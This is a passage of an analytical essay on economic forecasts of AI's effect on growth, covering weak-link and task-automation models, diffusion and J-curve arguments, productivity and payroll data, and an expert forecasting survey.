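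Both figures are probably too low, because the formula holds the output of all other tasks constant, as if the people who used to do the cognitive work sat idle. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were as productive there as everyone else, output would rise by a further factor of 1/(1 − s). Free software would then add about 4 percent, and perfect cognitive work, at a third of GDP and a σ of 0.3, would add 78 percent. The actual gain from perfect cognitive work is likely to be between 19 and 78 percent, since people take time to change occupations. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes this friction in its model of the years to 2030, in which workers who lose cognitive jobs must search for work in other occupations. Even a gain of 78 percent, spread over thirty years, would add only about two percentage points a year to growth. That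 would double the usual American rate, which most people would call a boom, but it is far short of explosive growth.

### How weak are the links?

The results in the table depend heavily on σ, which economists cannot observe directly. Jones and Tonetti start from studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital. Gechert and colleagues survey that literature and favour an elasticity of 0.3, Alwyn Young finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as upper limits on σ because firms also shift more tasks to machines when wages rise, which makes labour look easier to replace than it would be if the division of tasks stayed fixed. Still, at a σ of 0.7, perfect cognitive work would multiply GDP by 2.6 even if the displaced workers did nothing else.

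Their other evidence comes from computing. A computer chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s. Yet the share of US business income that goes to computers rose only from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share would have kept rising as computing became cheaper. With σ below one, the share should fall, because the price of computing falls faster than its use grows.

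This is good evidence about the computers that firms have used so far, but weaker evidence about AI, which may be able to do tasks that no earlier computer could. The formula also assumes that σ stays the same however much more plentiful one kind of work becomes than another, and nobody has observed an economy in which that ratio grew a millionfold.

### What machines have contributed since 1950

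Over long periods, machines get better at the tasks they already do and also take on new ones. Jones and Tonetti use American data to find out how much the new tasks have mattered. They split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × machines' lead

The lead is how much faster machines improve at their tasks than people do at theirs. The baseline covers people's improvement and everything else, such as better products. For US private business between 1950 and 2023, the baseline was −0.1 and the lead was 3.6, so growth was −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 percent a year. Almost all of it therefore came from machines. The low figure for people is less odd than it sounds because, as Jones and Tonetti remark, a college graduate without a computer is probably not much better at writing essays today than in 1950.

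They then estimate what would have happened if machines had improved just as fast but had taken over no more tasks from people after 1950. The economy would have lost 87 percent of its later TFP growth. As machines improve at a fixed set of tasks, those tasks become cheap and account for a shrinking share of spending, so each further improvement adds less to growth. Capital's share of income, which was 42 percent in 2023, would have fallen almost to zero. In retailing, if machines had taken over no more tasks after 1987, half of the growth that followed would have been lost.

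If AI works the same way, further improvements in coding will add little once code is cheap, and sustained growth will require AI to move on to other work. Tabarrok complains that Acemoglu leaves out new tasks, but Jones and Tonetti's model has none either. It treats an invention as a new way to do an old task, as when a farmer tills the soil first by hand, then with an ox and finally with a satellite-guided tractor. They chose this approach partly for simplicity, and report that a more complicated version with new kinds of goods gave many of the same predictions.

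The 87 percent rests on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. By this measure, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from a third in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. The result is quite sensitive to these estimates. If automation proceeded at half the estimated speed, the machines' lead shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. With σ at 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss is 57 percent. It seems plausible on other grounds that machines taking on new tasks drove much of past growth, but the exact share deserves little weight.

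### When automation speeds up research

Everything so far leaves out science, as do the task-based forecasts. Jones and Tonetti include it in their model of the future, where firms spend a fixed share of output on research. Research produces ideas, which improve machines much more than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks, which raises output and funds more research, a loop Jones and Tonetti call a flywheel.

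In the model, ideas tend to become harder to find, which counteracts the self-reinforcing growth. With values taken from earlier work, each time the stock of ideas doubles, it takes eight times as much research effort to keep ideas growing at the same rate.

The model produces two forecasts, which differ in how fast machines improve relative to people. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern in private business, and machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth then rises slowly, from 2 percent a year to about 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than if growth had never accelerated. In the second, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry, 9.5 points a year faster than people. Growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and incomes become infinite around 2060 unless some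 essential tasks remain for people. Since no real economy can have infinite income, this result means that growth keeps accelerating until the model no longer makes sense.

These figures come from the March 2026 draft and have changed between versions. Jones and Tonetti's January draft put income in 2060 at 19 percent above the old trend, compared with 13 percent in the March draft. Jones's May slides put it at 15 percent and raise 2040 growth in the computer-industry case from just under 10 percent to 13 percent. The history-based case starts slowly in every version. The computer-industry case has already overestimated growth in its first years. It starts in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent a year, roughly double the pace of US labour productivity growth since mid-2022. An economy could still join that path later, but the explosion would then come later too.

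### What growth needs in order to explode

In the model, long-run growth depends on what happens to the last few tasks. In one of the three cases Jones and Tonetti consider, people must always do 3 percent of tasks, and growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. This is an extreme form of Baumol's cost disease, named after the economist William Baumol, who observed that slowly improving work such as teaching takes up a growing share of total spending as everything else gets cheaper. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) had already used his insight to show that growth can remain steady under nearly complete automation, and that the same limit can prevent explosive growth when AI automates research.

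If machines can eventually do every task, growth keeps accelerating as they improve. Output then depends on capital alone: Y = B · K, where Y is output, B is the productivity of machines and K is capital. Machines can also build more machines without more workers. Suppose the economy invests 20 percent of output, 5 percent of its capital wears out each year, and each dollar of capital yields 40 cents of output a year. Capital then grows by 0.20 × 0.40 − 0.05, or 3 percent a year. Doubling the machines' productivity raises that rate to 11 percent, and doubling it again raises it to 27 percent. Each improvement permanently raises the growth rate, whereas in an economy with weak links it raises only the level of output, and by less each time.

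Between these two lies the possibility that people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. Whether growth explodes then depends on a number that Jones and Tonetti call Φ, which measures the strength of the flywheel. They give a convenient approximation:

Φ ≈ [h + x/(1 − σ)] / g

Here h is the rate at which people improve at their tasks (0.5 percent a year), x is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year, and g is the initial growth of total output (3 percent). Growth explodes if Φ is above one. Φ is just under one if x is 1.7 percent, its historical value, and about two if x is 4 percent, the computer industry's value.

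Historical data therefore put the economy almost exactly at the threshold for explosive growth, where the strength of the flywheel, Φ, equals 1. In the January draft, Φ was just high enough for an eventual explosion, but in the March draft it is slightly too low, at 0.95. In the approximation, x would only have to rise to 1.75 percent to reach the threshold. Even so, crossing it would change little for a very long time. A rough formula in the same paper gives the number of years until an explosion as 1/[(Φ − 1) × initial growth], which is 1,000 years if Φ is 1.05 and growth is 2 percent a year. For an explosion within a few decades, AI would have to speed up automation greatly.

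Several other economists think AI might make growth explode. Jones and Tonetti cite models in which this happens because AI automates the production of both goods and ideas, including Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). Automating both is a demanding condition. If AI automated research completely but people still did essential work in factories and hospitals, those people would have to put better ideas into practice before output rose.

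Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2025) consider a narrower change, the automation of AI research. They set bottlenecks aside and study whether this automation could offset diminishing returns to research. A simplified version shows what an explosion would require. Suppose the growth rate of AI's ability A is proportional to R/A^b, where R is research effort and b measures how quickly further progress gets harder. While people do the research, R rises slowly and progress tends to slow. Once AI does the research, better AI means more research effort, so R is proportional to A^m. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(m−b), and progress accelerates if m is larger than b.

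If AI only replaces its own researchers, m is about one. It could be higher if AI also designed better chips and earned the money to buy more of them, since each adds another loop. Jones and Tonetti's figure for ideas in general corresponds to a b of 3, and a single loop would fizzle out at that value. But AI research may well run into diminishing returns more slowly than the rest of science. That is an empirical question, and we can't settle it from the history of the whole economy.

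Even an explosion in AI's abilities would not by itself cause an explosion in GDP, because the improved AI would also have to overcome the weak links in the rest of the economy. Research has weak links too, if each new idea has to wait for an experiment. Jones and Tonetti cite work by another economist, Benjamin Jones, which suggests that such bottlenecks may limit the effect on growth even when AI does research and development.

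### Objections to the slow forecast

In the most useful criticism of Jones and Tonetti's model, *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) says the model is a reasonable account of past automation but has nothing in it that is particularly about AI. Coey was responding to the January draft, but the March draft has the same basic structure.

One of Coey's complaints is that the model has a single stock of ideas, which improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern. Real companies would aim their research at whatever was holding them back. Jones's own reasoning supports this, since he notes in his slides that weak links are scarce and so earn high returns, and high returns attract inventors. But inventors had the same incentive throughout the twentieth century, and machines still took over only about 2 percent of the remaining tasks each year. The criticism is therefore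 strongest if AI makes it much easier to solve a chosen problem, which it may.

Because the model puts all ideas into one stock, it also cannot represent AI that improves itself, the feedback loop that Davidson and colleagues study. It treats an advance in AI like an advance in washing machines, which speeds up later research only by making the whole economy richer. The missing loop is a serious gap in a forecast of AI's effect on growth, although adding it would not remove the weak links outside AI research.

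Coey also proposes adding digital workers, a form of labour that companies, unlike the human population, could expand by investing in it. This would help with the main drag on growth, the slow improvement in human labour. But the model already allows capital to replace people completely within any task, so digital workers would make a difference only in tasks that other machines do badly. They could do the work of any number of accountants, for example, but would need bodies to rewire an old building.

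Coey also suggests that AI could help people with the tasks it cannot take over. It might, for instance, talk an inexperienced electrician through a difficult repair. Jones and Tonetti assume that a machine either does a task or leaves it entirely to a person, and that people themselves improve by 0.5 percent a year, a figure they chose by "introspection", guided by their historical results. With AI's help, that rate could be much higher. This may matter more than it first appears to, because if some tasks always remain for people, that rate determines the long-run growth of the whole economy.

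Coey also doubts that numbers from the past forty years still apply, because AI may make research itself more efficient. Coey admits that suggesting extensions is much easier than building them and gives no alternative forecast.

Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040, and disagrees with Jones and Tonetti almost entirely about dates. Jones and Tonetti list jobs that people will probably still do for several decades, including caring for a confused dementia patient at night, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate deal. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outdo people by about 2030 at whichever of these jobs growth depends on, and expects general-purpose robots at around the same time. Bayesian Investor argues that once human labour is no longer the weak link, a low σ will not matter much, and the remaining limits will be things like energy.

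The logic is sound, and Jones and Tonetti's own full-automation case reaches the same conclusion. The date is much more doubtful. Bayesian Investor relies on measurements by the evaluation group METR, which show rapid growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and claims that the pattern will carry over from mental to physical work. Progress on computer tasks is only indirect evidence about robots, and manufacturers would also have to build those robots in large numbers. An energy shortage would be another weak link and could slow growth after 2030, much as a shortage of electricians could.

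None of these objections shows that powerful AI must bring fast growth. In models with weak links, the economy can grow slowly even while AI does most mental work better than people. Even AGI might not bring large productivity gains quickly if it did only mental work and people still had to do much of the rest. Jones, who thinks weak links could let the harms arrive before the benefits, does not infer from slow growth that AI will be weak.

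## How fast AI spreads and what the productivity figures show

Growth can stay slow even without weak links, because people and organisations take years to make good use of a technology that already works. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor base their case on diffusion, the spread of a technology from invention into products and everyday use. They expect AI to change the economy as deeply as electricity did, but only over decades.

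### From new methods to everyday use

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish AI methods, such as large language models, from the applications that companies build with them, and from adoption, when people and firms start using those applications and change how they work. Progress at one stage need not bring progress at the next. GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top tenth of candidates on the bar exam, but a law firm needs a product that finds the right precedents and never invents one, and its lawyers then have to learn when to trust it.

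Unreliability delays AI applications most where mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero could learn to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself, because losing a game harms no one. Self-driving cars also improve with experience, but developers could not safely start them on the hardest roads, so progress took over two decades. A tool from the software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so its predictions relied partly on doctors having spotted the sepsis.

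Adoption also causes delays. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that this use made up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor regard this adoption as slow, and it is slow relative to the number of users.

Diffusion looks fast, however, next to Acemoglu's forecast. Both ends of the range imply that people got about 25 percent more done in the hours when they used AI, close to the 27 percent he took from early experiments. Scaling the gain down by labour's share of costs, as his formula does, gives a rise in TFP of roughly 0.07 to 0.46 percent. That is between a tenth and seven-tenths of what he expects over ten years, at a time when ChatGPT had been available for less than two. The estimate assumes that people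 turned the time they saved into extra output, which is far from certain. Still, diffusion that is slow by Narayanan and Kapoor's standards can be fast enough for productivity gains to exceed the lowest forecasts.

The speed of AI's spread is disputed. Generative AI reached 40 percent of American adults within two years, whereas personal computers had reached 20 percent after three. Narayanan and Kapoor object that this comparison ignores how expensive a computer was and how many hours people spent on each technology. They add in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "deployment is not diffusion". OpenAI can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after the first "thinking" models came out, fewer than 1 percent of ChatGPT users chose them on any given day.

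Their main precedent is electrification, as the economic historian Paul David described it. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors did little for measured productivity. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor and leaving everything else in place. The large gains came when they rebuilt their factories around the production line, which also required different managers, different training and workers with more freedom to make decisions. Each industry had to learn what worked by trial and error.

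AI may need less rebuilding than that. An agent that can read a company's documents and use its existing software fits into an office much as a new employee does, and a more capable agent fits in more easily. If so, better AI methods also speed up adoption. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many of the obstacles lie outside the technology, and mention air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century equipment despite the obvious drawbacks. Their reply is convincing for air traffic control and hospitals, but much less so for marketing or software, where a firm can change how it works without asking anyone.

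They expect slow effects even if AI's abilities keep advancing rapidly, so they don't think an impressive new model should count against their view. Their view therefore has to be judged by evidence about how AI is used and what effects that use has. They also think people can keep advanced AI under control, but for largely separate reasons.

### Why early gains may not show up

Reorganisation also distorts the productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson have studied this distortion, called the productivity J-curve, in which measured productivity first falls below its true path and later rises above it. In his essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson explains that when a firm pays a team to build an office, statisticians count the building as output, but when it pays the same team to redesign the business around AI, they count the wages as a cost and don't count the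 redesign as output.

Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. In the first year it moves 10 of them to work on a redesign. Output falls to 90 units and measured productivity falls by 10 percent, although the redesign may be worth as much as the ten missing units. In the second year all 100 return to production, and the redesign lets them make 104 units. Measured productivity rises by almost 16 percent, but the firm is only 4 percent more productive than it was at the start. Part of that 4 percent is a return on the first year's investment, which statisticians never recorded as capital.

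Syverson and his colleagues found that, with earlier technologies, the figures could understate productivity for well over a decade, by a cumulative 10 percent or more. Slow measured growth is therefore weak evidence that AI is achieving nothing. But a dip in measured productivity is also weak evidence of hidden gains, because the same dip would appear if firms had wasted their money on AI.

For the J-curve to hide one percentage point of growth a year for five years, firms' unrecorded investment would have to rise by about 5 percent of the economy's output. The J-curve could therefore easily hide gains of the size that modest forecasters expect, but an explosion in growth would soon show up in the figures.

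### Workers, projects and firms

Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, match each stage of AI's spread to the evidence that can measure it. Benchmarks test methods, uplift studies test products by comparing people with and without AI, surveys track early adoption, and economic statistics eventually show the reorganisation that follows. The measured effects are generally smaller at later stages.

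Modest forecasters built their estimates on early studies that found clear productivity gains from AI in customer service and professional writing. In a later trial, reported in METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), 16 programmers worked through 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden on each task. They took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 percent faster. AI coding tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown may no longer mean much. The programmers' mistake about their own speed matters more, because many other estimates depend on self-reports.

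Uplift studies measure how much AI helps with parts of a job. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder test, in which AI agents attempt whole freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, such as architectural designs and video animations. An agent succeeds if its result is at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 percent in November 2026, while two other recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, reached about 21 percent.

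A rise from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in thirteen months is hard to reconcile with forecasts that hold AI's abilities near their 2023 level. Its economic value is less obvious, because a client cannot know in advance which projects the agent will get right. Suppose that checking a finished project costs 20 percent as much as hiring a professional, that the agent itself costs almost nothing, and that a professional redoes every failure from scratch. With a success rate p, the cost relative to hiring a professional from the start is

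0.20 + (1 − p)

At a success rate of 2.5 percent, using AI adds 17.5 percent to the cost, so a sensible client would not use it. At 21 percent, the client roughly breaks even. At 41.3 percent, using AI saves about 21 percent. AI can therefore improve a great deal without affecting productivity and then become worth using within a few months, so low use in 2024 or 2025 is a poor guide to use in 2028.

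The index still measures freelance projects, which are unusually easy to hand over because they come with a written brief and end with a file. Most employees also have to find out what a colleague meant, notice that a plan has changed and take the blame when something goes wrong. Agents may do much worse at these things, so the 41.3 percent is not an estimate of the share of office work that AI could take over.

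*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years. That is nearly half a percentage point a year, towards the upper end of what modest forecasters predict.

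These answers fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account, since a firm can buy AI long before it reorganises around it. But executives may be no better than programmers at judging how AI has affected their work. Few firms could detect a half-percent change in their own productivity, and a manager who has noticed nothing will report no effect, so the survey is better evidence against large gains than against small ones.

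### Young workers

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) study employment using payroll records, which do not depend on anyone's impressions. The records come from ADP, which runs payroll for other firms. In their August 2026 revision, they follow the same set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. They sort occupations into five equal groups by exposure to AI, using the same ratings by Eloundou and colleagues that Acemoglu used.

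They find no sign that AI is destroying jobs across the economy. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 percent in the whole sample and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group of occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of these young workers in the exposed groups is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three (an index of 89 instead of 110), up from a 15 percent shortfall a year earlier. Older workers show no comparable gap.

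Firms seem to have hired fewer young people instead of dismissing the ones they had. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment has held steady or grown where people use it to support their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge from textbooks and manuals more easily than knowledge from long practice, which would put beginners at a disadvantage.

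The researchers describe these patterns but do not claim to have shown that AI caused them. The gap remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked. But it shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and exposed occupations were already on a somewhat different path before ChatGPT. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the revision, adds that estimates allowing for changes in each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the calculation is set up. AI probably explains some of the gap, but nobody can yet say how much.

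Even if AI explained the whole gap, the effect on productivity would be small. Suppose young people in exposed jobs would normally supply 3 percent of all working hours. A 19 percent shortfall would then remove just under 0.6 percent of total hours. If output did not fall, labour productivity would be about 0.6 percent higher after three and a half years, or less than 0.2 points a year. AI could therefore seriously damage the prospects of one group of workers while its effect on productivity stayed within the modest forecasts.

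### The national figures

The latest productivity figures for the whole American economy look strong. The Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports the preliminary official figures, published on 5 November. In the third quarter, labour productivity rose at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, because output grew at 3.7 percent and hours worked at only 0.1 percent. Since the end of 2019 productivity has grown by 2.2 percent a year, compared with 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019.

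Quarterly productivity growth is very erratic. The first estimate for the second quarter of 2026 was an annual rate of 1.4 percent, later revised to 2.1 percent. The 0.7-point revision is as large as the entire improvement on the 2007–2019 average and ten times the yearly gain Acemoglu expects from AI. Growth over a full year is steadier, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* covers the year to the third quarter of 2026.

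Some economists think that AI is already lifting these numbers. Brynjolfsson argued in the Financial Times in February 2026 that an AI take-off had become visible in the productivity data and that the economy was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to the harvest phase. When the government reported a 4.9 percent rate of productivity growth for the third quarter of 2025, The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* also linked it to heavy business investment in AI.

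However, investment in AI is different from gains from using it. Building a data centre adds to the economy's output even if nobody ever does useful work with it. Brynjolfsson's version avoids this confusion but requires the gains to come early, and he and his colleagues found that earlier technologies could depress measured productivity for more than a decade. AI might be quicker, but measured productivity should still understate actual productivity in the early years of a J-curve, so the J-curve alone gives no reason to credit AI with a sudden improvement.

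The timing also fits poorly with AI as the cause of the faster productivity growth. Syverson dates it from mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release and well before firms were spending much on AI. He notes that Americans were then changing jobs and starting businesses at an unusually high rate, which can raise productivity by moving people to work that suits them better. AI could still have become the main cause later, and he thinks its role becomes more plausible the longer the faster growth lasts.

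Comparing sectors is a better test, because AI should have helped most where firms use it most. Syverson calculated each sector's contribution to national productivity growth by multiplying the sector's productivity growth by its share of all working hours. He then compared the change in that contribution between 2007–2019 and 2019–2025 with the share of the sector's firms using AI in a 2025 Census Bureau survey. Information, finance and professional services use AI most, while mining, construction, and hotels and restaurants use it least.

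Productivity improved more in the sectors that use AI more, but the relationship is weak enough that it could be due to chance. It is weak largely because retail productivity accelerated a great deal with little use of AI. Leaving retail out more than doubles the correlation, though Syverson warns that dropping an inconvenient sector is statistically dangerous. The comparison also includes the effects of everything else that has happened since 2019. Office-based sectors differ from restaurants and building sites in many ways, including how well they coped with the pandemic, and generative AI was in wide use for only the second half of the period.

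Philip Luck, an economist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, makes a fuller case against crediting AI in *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*. By his figures, productivity growth rose from 1.3 percent a year from 2013 to 2019 to 2.4 percent since 2022. Output grew at about the same pace in both periods, but annual growth in labour input fell by about 1.3 percentage points. Luck acknowledges that labour-saving technology could cause this, but he would then expect firms to be installing more capital, and growth in capital slowed too. Defenders of the J-curve can answer that firms are adding capital that the statistics don't record. Luck allows for this, but thinks the measurement error would have to be dramatic.

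Luck's explanation is labour hoarding. Many firms kept more workers than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover. When they later let their workforces shrink, output per hour rose without any new technology. Luck tested this explanation against AI across industries. Growth in hours later slowed most in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers, even after he controlled for exposure to AI. None of six measures of AI exposure, including one built from about two million Claude conversations, predicted which industries would cut back on hours or see productivity accelerate.

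Luck also compares the present with earlier upturns. In the internet boom of 1995 to 2000, output growth rose to about 5 percent a year, from the usual 3, and productivity rose with it. After the financial crisis, productivity jumped because firms used fewer hours of labour, and he thinks today's figures look more like those. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes a measure of TFP that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. It grew by only 0.07 percent in the year to the first quarter of 2026, while labour productivity grew by roughly 2.5 percent.

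The comparison of industries is the best part of this case because it tests the two explanations against each other. But its productivity data end in 2024, before the recent leap in agents' abilities, and Luck says it rules out only effects large enough to shift productivity across whole industries by then. The San Francisco figure covers a single year of a volatile series. Slow growth in hours may also have causes other than hoarding. In Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics points to weak hiring and a slow-growing labour force.

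Weak hiring does little to show AI's effect, because firms that use AI in place of beginners and firms with too many workers would both hire less. Labour's share of output is similarly ambiguous. It fell to 53 percent in the third quarter, the lowest since records began in 1947, but automation would lower it, and so would a job market in which workers are afraid to ask for higher pay. In the Marketplace report, Nicole Cervi of Wells Fargo also thinks that productivity would be growing even faster if more people were changing jobs.

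On balance, Luck and Syverson give good reason to think that most of the improvement had causes other than AI, at least until 2024. Since then, AI could have contributed nothing or a few tenths of a percentage point a year, and we cannot tell which from the national figures.

### What a few years of data can settle

AI's effect on productivity is hard to find in national statistics. Suppose we knew what productivity growth would have been without AI, and that chance moved growth up or down by about one percentage point in a typical year. Averaged over n years, the chance error would be about 1/√n points. An effect of x points a year stands out clearly once it is twice that error, which takes 4/x² years.

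| AI's effect on yearly growth | Years of data needed |
|---|---|
| 0.07 points (Acemoglu's TFP forecast) | about 800 |
| 0.3 points (his formula with the two best-supported corrections) | 44 |
| 0.7 points (the whole improvement since the 2010s) | 8 |
| 1.5 points (Goldman Sachs) | 2 |
| 28 points (explosive growth) | less than 1 |

In practice nobody knows what growth would have been without AI, so the real waits are longer. National statistics will never confirm Acemoglu's figure or distinguish it from zero. They can only rule out much larger effects, and they have begun to do so. Explosive growth has not started. Even if AI caused all of the improvement since the 2010s, its contribution would be less than half of what Goldman Sachs predicts. So far the figures fit the modest forecasts better than a boom.

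The record is much less useful for choosing among the modest forecasts, and it does not especially favour the lowest. AI would need to account for only a tenth of the recent improvement to match Acemoglu's yearly rate. The record is also a poor guide to the rest of the decade, because several forecasts predict almost no effect so far. The Penn Wharton model puts AI's peak effect in the early 2030s, and Goldman Sachs's ten years of faster growth begin only after widespread adoption, so both forecasts are compatible with AI having little effect in 2026.

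The rest of the decade will also start with much better AI. The jump on the Remote Labor Index came after both the experiments behind the modest forecasts and the last of Luck's industry data. If firms turn that ability into output, the effect will appear first in the 2026 and 2027 figures for industries that use AI heavily. The national figure may also become more informative, because firms can shed the surplus workers of 2021 only once. If productivity is still growing at more than 2 percent a year in 2030, labour hoarding will no longer be a plausible explanation.

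## What economists expect if AI becomes very capable

An economist can forecast little growth from AI because she doubts that AI will become very capable, or because she doubts that very capable AI would add much to growth. Commentators who use the dismissal argument usually assume the first reason. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked the same people about both in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, so we can check that assumption.

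The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and included 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 401 members of the American public and 38 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. Respondents spent an average of eight hours on it and explained their answers in writing.

### Large advances, ordinary growth

Respondents judged how likely each of three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030 was:

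- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can review a body of research as well as a good PhD student and do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. Robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and laboratories that run themselves make rapid advances in solar cells. Robotaxis can drive anywhere a person can.
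- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work. It does better than any freelance software engineer or paralegal and finishes years of research in months or days. Robots can help in any home or factory.

AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a person. Karger and colleagues also told respondents that the scenarios covered only what AI could do, and that regulation, social norms or practical difficulties might delay its use.

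On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. They therefore saw a 61 percent chance of moderate or rapid progress, either of which would take AI well beyond a capable assistant by 2030. The AI experts put that chance at 62 percent.

Yet the economists expected ordinary growth. Their median forecast for GDP growth was 2.5 percent a year, both for 2025–2029 and for 2045–2049, compared with 2.4 percent over the previous five years. This is slightly optimistic, since official and private forecasters typically expect about 2 percent in the medium run. The economists also expected total factor productivity to grow by 1.2 percent a year up to 2030, about 0.2 points faster than in recent years. Even if AI caused all of that improvement, the forecast would be modest.

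| Group | Median chance of the rapid scenario | Expected GDP growth, 2045–2049 | Expected growth in the rapid scenario | Range in the rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 15% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 19% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The typical respondent put a 10 percent chance on growth below the range in the last column and a 10 percent chance on growth above it. The economists' median estimate of the chance of the rapid scenario is lower than their average of 14 percent because some gave much higher figures.

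In the rapid scenario, the median economist expected labour force participation (the share of people over 15 who have a job or are looking for one) to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050, with a range from 45.5 to 61. Part of this decline comes from an ageing population, since participation falls to about 59 percent even in the slow scenario. Karger and colleagues attribute the rest, roughly 10 million workers, to AI. In the rapid scenario, the richest tenth of households would also own 80 percent of the country's wealth, up from 71 percent.

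The US economy has grown at 3.5 percent a year before, notably in the decades after the Second World War. No group's median forecast is close to explosive growth.

The 3.5 percent may well be too low, because robots in the rapid scenario can do most physical work, which removes many of the weak links. An economist could still defend a low number by arguing that people will refuse to hand over certain tasks, that governments will forbid them to, or that energy will run short. But the dismissal argument depends on what forecasters believe about AI, and these economists expect unremarkable growth even from AI that outperforms people at most things. They can therefore forecast slow growth without thinking AI will be weak.

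### How much a growth forecast reveals

The spread of answers within each scenario suggests that the same economists expect both strong AI and slow growth. The medians alone cannot show this, because the low growth forecasts could come from different economists than those who expect great advances.

| Scenario | Median economist's growth forecast, 2045–2049 | Forecasts of the middle half of economists |
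|---|---|---|
| Slow | 2.0% | 1.6–2.5% |
| Moderate | 2.8% | 2.2–3.3% |
| Rapid | 3.5% | 3.0–4.5% |

An economist who forecasts 2.4 percent growth could easily be assuming slow or moderate AI progress, and one who forecasts 3.2 percent could be assuming moderate or rapid progress. Karger and colleagues also split the economists by how likely each thought the rapid scenario was. Those who gave it an above-median chance forecast slightly higher growth overall, but the two groups' forecasts overlapped heavily.

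A separate panel answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026. Its median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, twice as high as in the main survey, but forecast the same 2.5 percent growth for 2025–2029. These answers are compatible, because if rapid progress adds about one percentage point to growth, raising its chance from 10 to 20 percent should raise expected growth by only about 0.1 points. The panel consisted of different people, so the comparison does not show that anyone changed their mind. The panel forecast 3.0 percent growth for 2045–2049, higher than the main survey did, so its greater confidence in AI may have raised its long-run forecast.

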